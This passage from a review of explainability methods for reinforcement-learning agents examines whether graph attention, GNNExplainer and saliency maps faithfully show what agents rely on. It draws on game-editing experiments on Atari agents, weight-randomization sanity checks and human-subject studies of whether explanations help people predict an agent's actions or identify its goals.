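Some agents use a GNN as their policy, so the methods for explaining graph predictions apply to them directly. *CoLight* (2019) controls traffic lights with a network in which each intersection is a node. The network uses attention to combine information from nearby intersections, then outputs a value for each setting of the lights. In New York traffic data, for an intersection on a one-way avenue, the model assigned more attention to upstream intersections, where the traffic came from, than to downstream ones. In a simulated grid, attention to each neighbour rose and fell with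 the traffic arriving from it.

The paper takes this as a sign that the model captures the key information from its neighbours. The weights are plausible because they match what a traffic engineer would expect. To test whether they are also faithful, one would remove an upstream intersection's message and check whether the model sets the lights differently. Such a test would be useful because *CoLight* scores neighbours with a dot product. Shin and colleagues studied a GNN classifier that does the same and found that attention was only weakly related to the model's confidence.

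In *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues trained a graph attention policy to defend a simulated computer network. The graph's nodes are computers, and the policy chooses both a computer and an action, such as removing malicious software or setting up a decoy. They say the agent's actions are easier to explain because its inputs are concrete properties, such as the number of open ports. Readable inputs help, but they don't show which inputs led to a particular action. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (2024) says attention makes the models in its field more interpretable, but notes that none of the approaches it covers analyses the attention weights.

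Other work searches for a mask. *Efficient and Interpretable Robot Manipulation with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) adapts GNNExplainer to a robot policy that chooses which block to move. The adapted version keeps all the blocks as nodes and looks for the edges and features that preserve the policy's choice. It gives explanations such as "this block was chosen because of its relationship with these others, and the most important feature was its height". *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) uses a similar mask to find which link-path pairs matter most to a system that routes internet traffic. Operators can ask for fewer pairs when they need to act quickly and more when they want to study the system.

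Lee and Mitrai (2026) tested an explanation in *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems*, although their network learned from solved examples rather than rewards. The network sets the flow of liquid into a chemical reactor over 20 time steps. Its input is a graph whose nodes are the variables and constraints of the control problem. When they ran the network on GNNExplainer's subgraphs for one test case, the predicted flow changed by an average of 0.34 litres per minute. That is less than the network's average error of 0.75, so the subgraphs were close to sufficient. They did not test whether the subgraphs were necessary.

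Lee and Mitrai also compared the explanation of the first flow setting with the constraints that limit the true solution, and found a partial match. Oddly, two of the five highest-scoring edges involved the reactor's state near the end of the period. They suggest that the network may use this information, because it averages over the whole graph, or that GNNExplainer's search may have stopped at a poor solution. A sufficiency test can't distinguish between these possibilities, but removing those two edges and predicting the first setting again would help.

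The most thorough test of graph policies is in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, which covers teams of three, four and five simulated robots on three tasks. In one task, the robots must reach their goals without colliding, but each observes only its own position, speed and goal. They can avoid each other only by exchanging messages, so the links between them must matter. The study measured necessity and sufficiency at every time step over 50 runs per setting.

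On policies trained in the ordinary way, GNNExplainer did better than attention on the score that combines necessity and sufficiency. On a separate sufficiency score, which compares the full distribution over actions, attention was slightly better in five of the nine settings and GNNExplainer in four. GraphMask, which must either keep or drop each link entirely, did worst on both scores.

The training penalty on spread-out attention put attention ahead of GNNExplainer, and the success rate fell in only three of the nine settings, by at most five percentage points. But part of the gain may come from how the test treats partial weights. If a robot in a team of five spreads its attention evenly across the team, including itself, the explanation keeps every link at 20% strength. The necessity test, which removes the explanation, then leaves every link at 80% strength. If all the attention is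 on one link, the same test removes that link completely. Concentrated attention can therefore score better even if it is no better at identifying the links that matter. Cutting the same number of whole links for every method would make the comparison fairer.

Each score also covers only one time step. A message may barely change a robot's next movement but still prevent a collision ten steps later. To find such messages, one would have to cut a link for part of a run and check whether the team still completes its task.

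## Testing an agent's saliency map by changing the game

Video games are a good place to test whether a saliency map shows what an agent relies on, because a researcher can pause the game, change one thing and let the agent play on. Some researchers have planted a cue for the agent to use and checked whether the map highlights it. Others have moved or altered an object that the map highlights.

### Planted hints

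The best-known success is in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. The researchers trained new agents to copy an expert agent's actions. For some, they added a few hint pixels at the top of every frame that encoded the expert's most likely action, so these agents could play well by reading the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents received hint pixels with random values, so they had to use the game. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

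Perturbation saliency, the method that blurs one patch of the screen at a time, separated them clearly in all three games. The researchers then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of each kind, first without saliency maps and then with them. They asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

| | Can't tell | Agent with hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16% | 48% | 35% |
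| Video with maps | 16% | 26% | 58% |

The researchers also asked the students what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the agent with hints, 68% named the ball when they had no saliency maps, and 68% named the hint pixels when they had them.

The students watched the same clips twice, and no comparison group watched them twice without maps, so the second viewing could explain some of the improvement. It probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because students who changed their minds generally gave the highlighted dots as their reason. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the control agent.

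The planted hints were also easy to find because they never moved, were separate from everything else in the game, and showed the agent exactly what to do. A shortcut that uses an object every player watches would be much harder to spot on a map. The researchers also inferred from the training setup that the agents relied on the hints. Scrambling the hints in the trained agents' input would have confirmed this directly.

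### Claims that few researchers tested

Most agents have no planted cue, and people interpret their saliency maps by looking at them. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed this practice, collecting from a set of 90 papers 46 claims in which researchers used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of these claims included a proposed explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

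In one of the three, the researchers suspected from the maps that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorized its route. They placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent passed it by. In another, they suspected that a Space Invaders agent had a fixed habit of shooting from the left. They inverted the formation of enemy ships, and the agent repeated its routine and failed to clear them. In the third, they suspected that an agent steering a submarine had not learned to surface for air, and in further games it mostly died of suffocation.

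Many of the other claims would be hard to test. One described a diver in a game as "misunderstood as an enemy", and it is unclear what observation could show that an agent had not misunderstood the diver. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend stating in each claim which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results.

### Why change the game and not the picture

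Perturbation and object saliency change only the image the agent sees, not the state of the game. If a method blurs the ball, the ball is still there in the game, and the game would never draw such a frame. The altered frame is therefore out of distribution, like many of the graphs with parts removed in fidelity tests.

Changing pixels also doesn't reliably change the thing a claim is about. For example, the claim might be that an agent aims at tunnels in a wall of bricks. Blurring a tunnel makes it harder to see but doesn't move it. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's internal state, such as which bricks remain, and let the game draw the new frame. They used the rewritten Atari games from *Toybox* (2019), which a researcher can pause, edit and resume.

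This is a cleaner test because the ball, bricks and score in the new frame are all drawn as the agent normally sees them. However, the agent may still never have seen such a frame in training. A change to the state can also alter more than intended. For example, moving the player's character away from an enemy changes which paths and pellets are nearby. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention and try to choose changes that leave the relevant concept intact, such as mirroring the board.

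The method suits agents that respond only to the current input. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would not work well on agents with memory, because these agents may retain information from before the change.

### The Breakout tunnel

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims about agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm that Beylier and colleagues also studied. For each claim, they made Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency maps.

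The first claim is that Breakout agents learn to recognize tunnels and aim at them. These agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball through it, so that it bounces around behind the wall and scores quickly. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which seems to support the claim. If the claim is true, the highlighted region should move with the tunnel.

The saliency on the tunnel weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right. Because the paddle was on the right in the original frame, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but the original pattern did not reappear. Mirroring the whole scene did not restore it either.

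The result is strong evidence against the idea that the maps reveal a general skill of aiming at tunnels, but it doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful. An agent that had learned to use tunnels only in certain places would respond differently when the tunnel moved, and a faithful map should then change too. To tell whether the map is unfaithful or the agent's skill is limited to certain places, researchers would also have to measure what the agent does, such as how often it sends the ball into the relocated tunnel.

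### The score in Amidar

Amidar resembles Pac-Man in that the player travels along the paths of a board and avoids enemies. In the agent's saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues considered whether the agent was using the score to track its position on a memorized route. The game is deterministic, so a given score would tend to appear at the same point on the route in every game.

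They altered the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps
- changing it to a random number every 5 to 20 time steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

All four changes reduced the agent's reward, typically because it died earlier, but the brightness of the score in the object saliency maps stayed close to what it was in the unaltered game. Atrey and colleagues measured how far reward and saliency each departed from the unaltered game over the first 1,000 time steps, then correlated the two departures. For object saliency, the correlations ranged from 0.04 when the score was fixed to 0.27 when it kept resetting. They were between −0.10 and −0.02 for perturbation saliency, and the three reported for Jacobian saliency were between 0.26 and 0.29.

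The text of *Exploratory Not Explanatory* calls all but one of the object saliency correlations insignificant, but its appendix gives very small p-values for three of the four. The correlations are still weak, since even one of 0.27 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Some of the correlation may also arise because, when the agent died early, the researchers froze the reward and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps, which makes both depart from their values in the original game at the same moment.

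Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, because the maps look alike whether the agent plays well or badly. This is a useful warning to anyone who hopes to spot a failing agent from its map. But the map also marked the score as important, and changing the score hurt the agent's play, which supports the most basic reading of the map.

There is also no reason for the score to become less salient when it shows the wrong number. A driver with a faulty speedometer may drive at the wrong speed while still relying on it. Object saliency measures how much the output would change if the score disappeared, and that amount can stay the same whatever the score shows. The maps did not show how the agent used the score, and they were not designed to contain that information.

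### The distance of enemies

The third claim came from watching the maps during play. Enemies in Amidar seemed brighter when they were close to the player, which suggests that the agent notices nearby enemies and avoids them. To check whether the pattern was real, Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and compared the saliency of each of the five enemies with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured the saliency again.

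When the researchers moved the enemies, distance had almost no effect on object saliency. The correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was significant. In ordinary play, the correlations varied from enemy to enemy and did not all have the same sign.

The results for perturbation saliency are more mixed than the paper's summary, which reports no correlation. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when closer to the player, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, so viewers of those maps would have noticed a real pattern. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, only one enemy still showed a significant effect, and it was small (−0.13), so distance itself was probably not the main reason for the pattern. Enemies near the player may differ from distant ones in other ways, such as where on the board the encounter takes place.

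The analysis fits a straight line through all distances, so it could have missed a more specific effect. For example, an agent might respond only to an enemy a few steps ahead on the same path. The experiment also measured saliency, not avoidance, so it doesn't show whether the agent had learned to dodge.

### Exploratory or explanatory?

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but should not be treated as explanations. Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion, since it comes from two games and one type of agent, and they picked the claims by looking for unusual, interesting or popular behaviours. They describe their choice of model as arbitrary, because their aim was to demonstrate a method of testing.

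More importantly, the three claims go beyond what a saliency map shows. A map gives the effect of blurring, removing or slightly changing part of one frame, and contains nothing about aiming, memorized routes or avoidance. The experiments therefore refute, or fail to support, people's interpretations of the maps, but leave open whether the maps are accurate about the effects they measure. People rarely use a map just to learn what would happen if a patch of the screen were blurred. They want such an interpretation, so the warning applies to most uses of these maps.

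The maps did match behaviour when Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks in Breakout and added a second ball to Pong. They tested only the prediction that a heavily marked object should matter to behaviour, which is a weaker claim than "the agent aims at tunnels". Their results are compatible with the conclusion of Atrey and colleagues, because both groups hold that saliency alone cannot establish what a policy uses. Beylier and colleagues use the maps to make predictions and then test them on the agent.

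### The opponent in Pong

Pong provides a clearer example of a saliency map that looks sensible but misleads. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that maps of trained agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which would lead a viewer to conclude that the agents watch everything that matters. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

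The opponent's paddle follows the ball, and their vertical positions have a correlation above 0.99, so an agent can place its own paddle by looking at the opponent's. Delfosse and colleagues discovered this through a different kind of agent, which chooses actions with a decision tree over named quantities. One of the quantities it used was the vertical distance between the two paddles. When the researchers removed the opponent from the agent's input and trained again, the new agent could play both versions of the game, so the opponent's position is not necessary for playing well.

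Delfosse and colleagues say the result casts doubt on the faithfulness of such maps. The map correctly marked the opponent, though, since the agents needed it. Its weakness is that it marked the opponent, the ball and the agent's paddle alike, and a viewer will assume that the ball matters most. The agents had also never met an invisible opponent, so part of the collapse may be due to the unfamiliar screen. A second version of the game, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, is less open to this objection.

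In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to many more games. They created over 224 variations of 33 Atari games by overwriting values in the games' memory. Most variations make the game easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars.

Agents trained on the original games did much worse on most of the variations. The most robust of the standard deep agents, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the main comparison. People who had practised on the original games generally did better on the variations, with clear improvements in 13 of the 15.

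Blüml and colleagues argue that only changing the game can expose an agent's shortcuts, because a map may mark all the right objects while the agent uses them in the wrong way. Their experiments give more support to the claim about changing the game than to the claim about maps, since they did not compute maps for these agents and compare them with the failures. A drop in score also doesn't identify the shortcut. An agent may fail on a road with stationary cars because it relied on the cars' movement, or because its network responds badly to any unfamiliar scene. The human results show that the task has not become harder, but they can't distinguish between these two explanations.

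*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) compared saliency maps with failures in agents that controlled simulated robot arms. The agents had to reach a target, and some had trained with randomly varied visuals. They were then tested with a distracting object of a different shape added to the scene. For one arm, two agents trained without the varied visuals each lost more than 70% of their performance, although one had a lot of saliency on the distractor and the other had very little. For the other arm, among agents trained with varied visuals, the one with saliency on the distractor lost less performance than the one without it.

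This evidence is a more direct test of the maps than the tunnel experiment, because the prediction is only about whether a marked object matters. However, it still compares a map of single frames with success over a whole attempt. A distractor that affects each movement only slightly could still make the arm miss after many movements.

### Scrambling the network

Another test changes the agent instead of the game. If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should look different when the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two checks for image classifiers on this idea.

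In the first test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting with the output layer and working back one layer at a time. After each step, they made a new map and compared it with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network learned no real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

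The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both checks, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. It computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. Adebayo and colleagues point out that these pictures resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in an image without using any model.

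When the researchers ignored the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores, the maps still resembled the originals after several layers had been randomized, and the bird in the picture was still visible. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost at once. Someone who looks only at which regions are bright could easily mistake a random network's map for a trained network's.

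Passing the check is weak evidence that a map is faithful, though failing it is a bad sign. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two independent noise maps have nothing in common. They also explain that a faithful map should keep some of its structure after the scrambling, because the lower layers still have their trained weights. If those layers do not respond to a patch of lawn, no output layer on top of them can respond to it either, so the patch should stay dark before and after. In their tests, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients when they scrambled the network but considerably better when they covered up the marked parts of the image.

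The choice of task also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two possible targets, such as a shape and a digit, and compared models trained to recognize different targets. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the check.

### The same check on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the weight check to agents for Ms. Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They compared five methods that alter the input, including perturbation saliency and SARFA, on 1,000 frames from each game. Most maps changed substantially as the researchers randomized more layers.

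Perturbation saliency was the main exception. Randomizing the output layer had little effect on its maps, although this layer determines which action the agent takes. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find the cause. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of summing the changes across all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

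The formula shows why this could happen. Suppose the output layer multiplies the last hidden list of numbers, h, by a matrix W, and that blurring a patch changes h to h′. Perturbation saliency is then

S = ½ |W(h − h′)|²

If the entries of W are random and independent, with mean 0 and variance v, and there are n actions, the average value of S is

½ · n · v · |h − h′|²

This depends on how far the patch moves h but not on the direction, so it doesn't depend on anything W had learned. The patches that change the hidden layer most will tend to stay bright. With a single action, the score depends on whether the change in h points towards that action or away from it, which the output layer's weights determine. The maze example showed how summing over all actions can exaggerate the importance of the lives display, and these experiments show a similar problem in trained agents.

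Huber and colleagues also measured whether the marked pixels influence the output. They started with a completely covered frame and uncovered about 1.2% of it at a time, beginning with the pixels that the map ranked highest. A good map should restore the agent's output quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. One of their measures was the chosen action's advantage, meaning how much its value exceeds the general value of the state. They covered the frame either in black or with random pixel values, and they included random maps for comparison:

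| Game | SARFA, black cover | Random map, black cover | SARFA, random cover | Random map, random cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA does better than a random map in every game when the cover is black and worse in every game when the cover is random. The differences under the random cover are mostly small compared with the variation between frames, so SARFA is best treated as no better than chance there. These SARFA maps were made by covering patches in black. When Huber and colleagues made the maps by blurring instead, the pattern roughly reversed. SARFA's score for Ms. Pacman under the random cover rose to 1.12, and its scores under the black cover fell to about the level of random maps.

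A map that does well in such a test therefore shows how the agent responds to one kind of alteration. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so covering an object in black resembles removing it, and viewers often want to know the effect of removing an object. Random pixels don't resemble anything in the game, so if the two tests disagree, the black one is usually more relevant. Neither test is a substitute for editing the game itself.

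### A game machine with a known answer

In all these tests, researchers have to infer what the agent uses, because nobody has an independent account of it. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, built a system for which such an account exists. They reimplemented the Atari 2600 console, including its processor, memory and graphics chip, so that gradients can be computed through it. On all 64 games they tested, their two versions matched the memory and screen of a reference emulator exactly, frame by frame.

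An ordinary console has no useful gradients, because it works with whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions. Maier and colleagues therefore pair each exact value with a smooth approximation and combine them as

value = soft + stop(hard − soft)

Here "hard" is the exact value and "soft" is the approximation. The function stop returns its input unchanged, but the program treats the result as a constant when it computes gradients. When the program runs forwards, the soft terms cancel and leave the hard value, so the game is exact. The gradients come only from the remaining soft term, so they are gradients of the approximation.

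Maier and colleagues demonstrated this on Space Invaders, where the joystick moves a cannon left and right. The plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number and a tiny change in the input doesn't move it. A saliency map would therefore show the joystick as having no effect. When they smoothed the position, all of the gradient fell on the cannon. Working backwards from a movement of the cannon to the right, they got +35.7 for pushing the joystick right, −35.7 for pushing it left, and 0 for up and down.

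The gradient map here is definitely wrong about a complex system, and we can establish that without arguing about plausibility. The successful version is less impressive as a test, because the researchers knew that the cannon's position was the obstacle and smoothed exactly that. Someone with an unfamiliar system wouldn't know what to smooth.

The emulator could show whether an explanation method finds the right memory cell, program byte or joystick direction behind a given pixel, but Maier and colleagues have not yet used it to compare methods. It cannot show what a trained agent uses, because the known connections run only as far as the screen, which is the agent's input. A method could trace the console's logic perfectly and still fail on a neural network, which spreads information over thousands of learned weights.

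It might still help with agents indirectly. In principle, a researcher could trace the gradient of an agent's output back to the pixels, and then through the console to the memory cells that hold the position of the ball or an enemy. This would give a saliency score for each quantity in the game instead of each pixel, which is closer to what people want to know. The scores would describe only the effects of small changes and would depend on the chosen smoothing. To check them, the researcher would still have to move the ball and see what the agent does.

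## Whether explanations help people understand a model

People may have read too much into the saliency maps of the Breakout tunnel. Researchers can find out what people learn from an explanation only by showing it to them and testing them.

### What the studies measure

Many studies only ask participants for their opinion, such as whether they liked an explanation, how confident they felt or how well they think they understood it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings are useful for mapping preferences but can't show whether an explanation works. They recommend giving people a task with a right answer. For reinforcement-learning agents, their suggestions include:

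- predicting the agent's next action
- picking the agent's goal from a list
- working out what would have to change for the agent to act differently

Researchers can also ask people to find a model's faults. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), for example, asked 60 people which agent was malfunctioning and how.

Predictions of the agent's next action are easy to score, but people can often guess the action from the game alone, and one action reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds of them. Identifying the agent's goal covers its longer-term behaviour, but researchers have to train a separate agent for every goal. The explanation also mustn't contain the answer, for example by naming the agent's next move when people are asked to predict it.

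### Predicting the next action

Iyer and colleagues tested their object saliency maps on 40 people at the University of Pittsburgh. In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pacman and then judged whether three saliency maps came from that clip or from another one, in which the character was in the same area but moved differently. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so they were still learning to read the maps.

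In the second task, participants watched a clip that stopped just before a decision and had to predict the character's next move. Before predicting, half saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw saliency maps of the same three frames. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. With about 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of several percentage points.

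The averages hide large differences between situations. In one trial, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Of the people with screenshots, 75% predicted that it would go for the cherry. Of those with maps, on which the pellets were dark, 60% correctly predicted that it would continue down. The maps helped people avoid the natural but wrong assumption that the agent would pursue the cherry. In another trial, the screenshot group did significantly better.

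The maps replaced the screenshots, so people in the map group could not see the walls or tell what each object was. Object saliency maps were therefore as useful as plain screenshots when shown in their place. No group saw both, although people would normally use a map alongside the screenshot.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, did include such a group. They recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course and built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four areas at each decision. The agent learned a separate action value for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones, and chose the action with the highest total:

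Q(s, a) = Σ Q꜀(s, a)

where the sum runs over the reward types c. One group saw these parts as bars for each action. A second group saw saliency maps, which showed how the values changed when the researchers altered an object, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy or changing its health by 30%. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only the game, the score and the agent's actions.

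At each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did, along with any explanation. The predictions therefore tested whether participants had learned about the agent from earlier explanations. Afterwards, participants described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars did better than people who didn't (p = 0.012), while the difference for saliency maps was marginal (p = 0.086). Both pooled comparisons include the group that saw both explanations, so they don't show that either one works alone.

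Participants may have earned some of the credit by repeating what was on the screen. The tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and 36 of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximizes its score had seen them. More impressively, eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for hitting friendly forts even when it was attacking enemies, a flaw in its values that its choices didn't reveal. All eight had seen the bars, which were shown to half the participants. If the bars had made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 256.

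The corresponding evidence for saliency maps is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. A split at least that favourable to the maps would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. No group's accuracy improved over the 14 decisions, and on three decisions the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. On one of these, the control group correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

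Explanations did sometimes help with individual decisions. On one decision, everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong, and those who got it right after seeing both explanations seem to have combined the two. Anderson and colleagues think opposite effects on different decisions cancel out in the averages. Choosing among four areas is also a coarse test, because guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares data from this game with data from one that has 144 possible actions.

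Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found a similar result for image classifiers in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Saliency maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation helped people learn which image features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very little help in predicting its output for new images.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people what an agent was trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards, so they knew each agent's goal:

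- eating dots
- eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible
- surviving
- losing a life as quickly as possible

They recruited 100 people online, and each answered 16 questions. In each question, participants saw a moment from the game with one of four explanations of the agent's decision, picked one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The explanations were:

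- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training
- a chart and text showing the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a SARFA saliency map for the next action

Each kind of explanation received 400 answers. In the table, a confident answer is one that the participant marked as "confident" or "very confident".

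| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of answers that were confident | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the videos raised accuracy well above chance for all four goals. Accuracy with the videos ranged from 40.5% for the agent that ate dots to 69.3% for the one that hunted pills and ghosts. The chart of expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, where accuracy was 50.5%. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign.

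The sentence about the next action did best for the agent that tried to survive, at 46.5%. Part of this was probably due to bias, because participants who read these sentences chose "survive" 36% of the time and so would often have been right about that agent regardless of what they read.

With SARFA maps, people answered correctly 22.5% of the time, close enough to the 25% expected by chance that guessing could easily produce it. But the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. People tended to mistake the agent that hunted pills and ghosts for the one that tried to survive, and vice versa. Towers and colleagues suggest that the objects people thought mattered for a given goal differed from those that mattered to the network.

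Participants' ratings of their own understanding were poor predictors of their accuracy. They rated their understanding of the next-action sentences almost as highly as that of the videos, although their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower. The chart of expected rewards came second in accuracy and last in self-rated understanding. Many participants were also overconfident. Of the 48 highest-confidence answers given after reading a next-action sentence, only 20.8% were correct. Confidence was related to accuracy mainly for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

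According to Towers and colleagues, earlier studies had found a similar pattern of poor performance combined with high confidence. One of them, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), tested whether people could rank an agent's priorities.

Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, the survey had no attention checks, and each person answered only four questions per explanation. The agents also sometimes played poorly given their goals. These problems would pull accuracy towards 25%, but the same people reached 53.0% with the videos, so carelessness can't explain the whole result.

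### Is this a fair test of a saliency map?

A SARFA map is designed to explain one action. Puri and colleagues drew a separate map for each of the top three moves in one chess position. Such a map cannot show what the move is expected to gain.

Suppose a ghost is to the right of Ms. Pacman. The agent whose goal is to survive moves left because of the ghost, and the agent whose goal is to lose a life moves right because of it. A faithful map would mark the ghost in both cases. People could tell the two agents apart by the direction of the move, but the map doesn't mark the move. People's failure to identify the agents' goals is therefore not evidence that SARFA maps are unfaithful.

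The study is better evidence about how people use explanations. Someone debugging an agent often wants to know its goal, and will be tempted to read one into whatever explanation is available. People gave confident answers to nearly half of the questions with SARFA maps, even though a map of a single frame may not contain enough information to answer them. A display that led people to answer "I can't tell" would have been safer.

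The comparison also favours the videos, because a clip shows the agent acting over many steps, which is close to showing its goal, though it reveals nothing about the network's computation. The study had no group that watched an ordinary clip of the same agent, so people may learn more from watching an agent play than from any picture of its inputs.

A saliency map should help people more when they are asked about what it marks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, most of the students who saw maps could name the hint pixels. In a similar test of SARFA, researchers would hide one object and ask people whether the agent would still choose the same action.

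### Finding the cause of a failure

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, got much better results with a different kind of explanation. They combined a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action, with a second network that works backwards. Given the action a user wanted and its result, the second network generates a picture of what the situation should have looked like beforehand for the agent to choose that action.

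Their agent makes coffee in a simulated world with odd recipes that can include lava. To make it fail, the researchers trained it in a fixed layout and then removed, moved or blocked something. They showed 70 people a video of each of four failures, with four snapshots from each video. For 37 of these people, every snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then chose one of four objects as the cause and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

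People found the cause 64.9% of the time with the generated pictures and 26.5% of the time without them. The pictures helped in all four scenarios. When an essential object had moved, accuracy was 86% with them and 33% without. The hardest scenario was a missing object that the recipe didn't need, where accuracy was 27% with the pictures and 3% without. People with the pictures took about as long as those without them and reported a lighter mental workload.

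This measures performance, and the effect is large. But the explanation nearly gave away the answer. If the snapshot shows a kitchen without a stove and the generated picture shows one with a stove, a participant only has to spot the difference. An ordinary photograph of the original kitchen might have worked as well, but the study didn't include that comparison. The result shows that people can find a fault when an explanation displays what changed, but not how much they learned about the agent's policy. Singh and colleagues hope that users could then steer an agent by changing its surroundings, but they did not test this.

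People who saw the pictures also reported more satisfaction and more trust. Their ratings rose along with their performance, unlike in the Ms. Pacman study. It is unclear whether the higher trust is a good result, because the agent failed every time.

### Studies of subgraph explanations

The human studies of graph explanations in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, *GraphXAIN* and *GNNXEMPLAR* measured only people's opinions. None tested whether people could predict a GNN's output, find a fault or answer any other question with a right answer.

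In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) wanted to know what makes people accept a subgraph as an explanation. Their method, GNN-MOExp, searches for small subgraphs that do well on two measures. The first is how closely the model's prediction on the subgraph matches its original prediction, a form of sufficiency. The second is how much that match changes when part of the subgraph is removed, relative to the size of the removed part.

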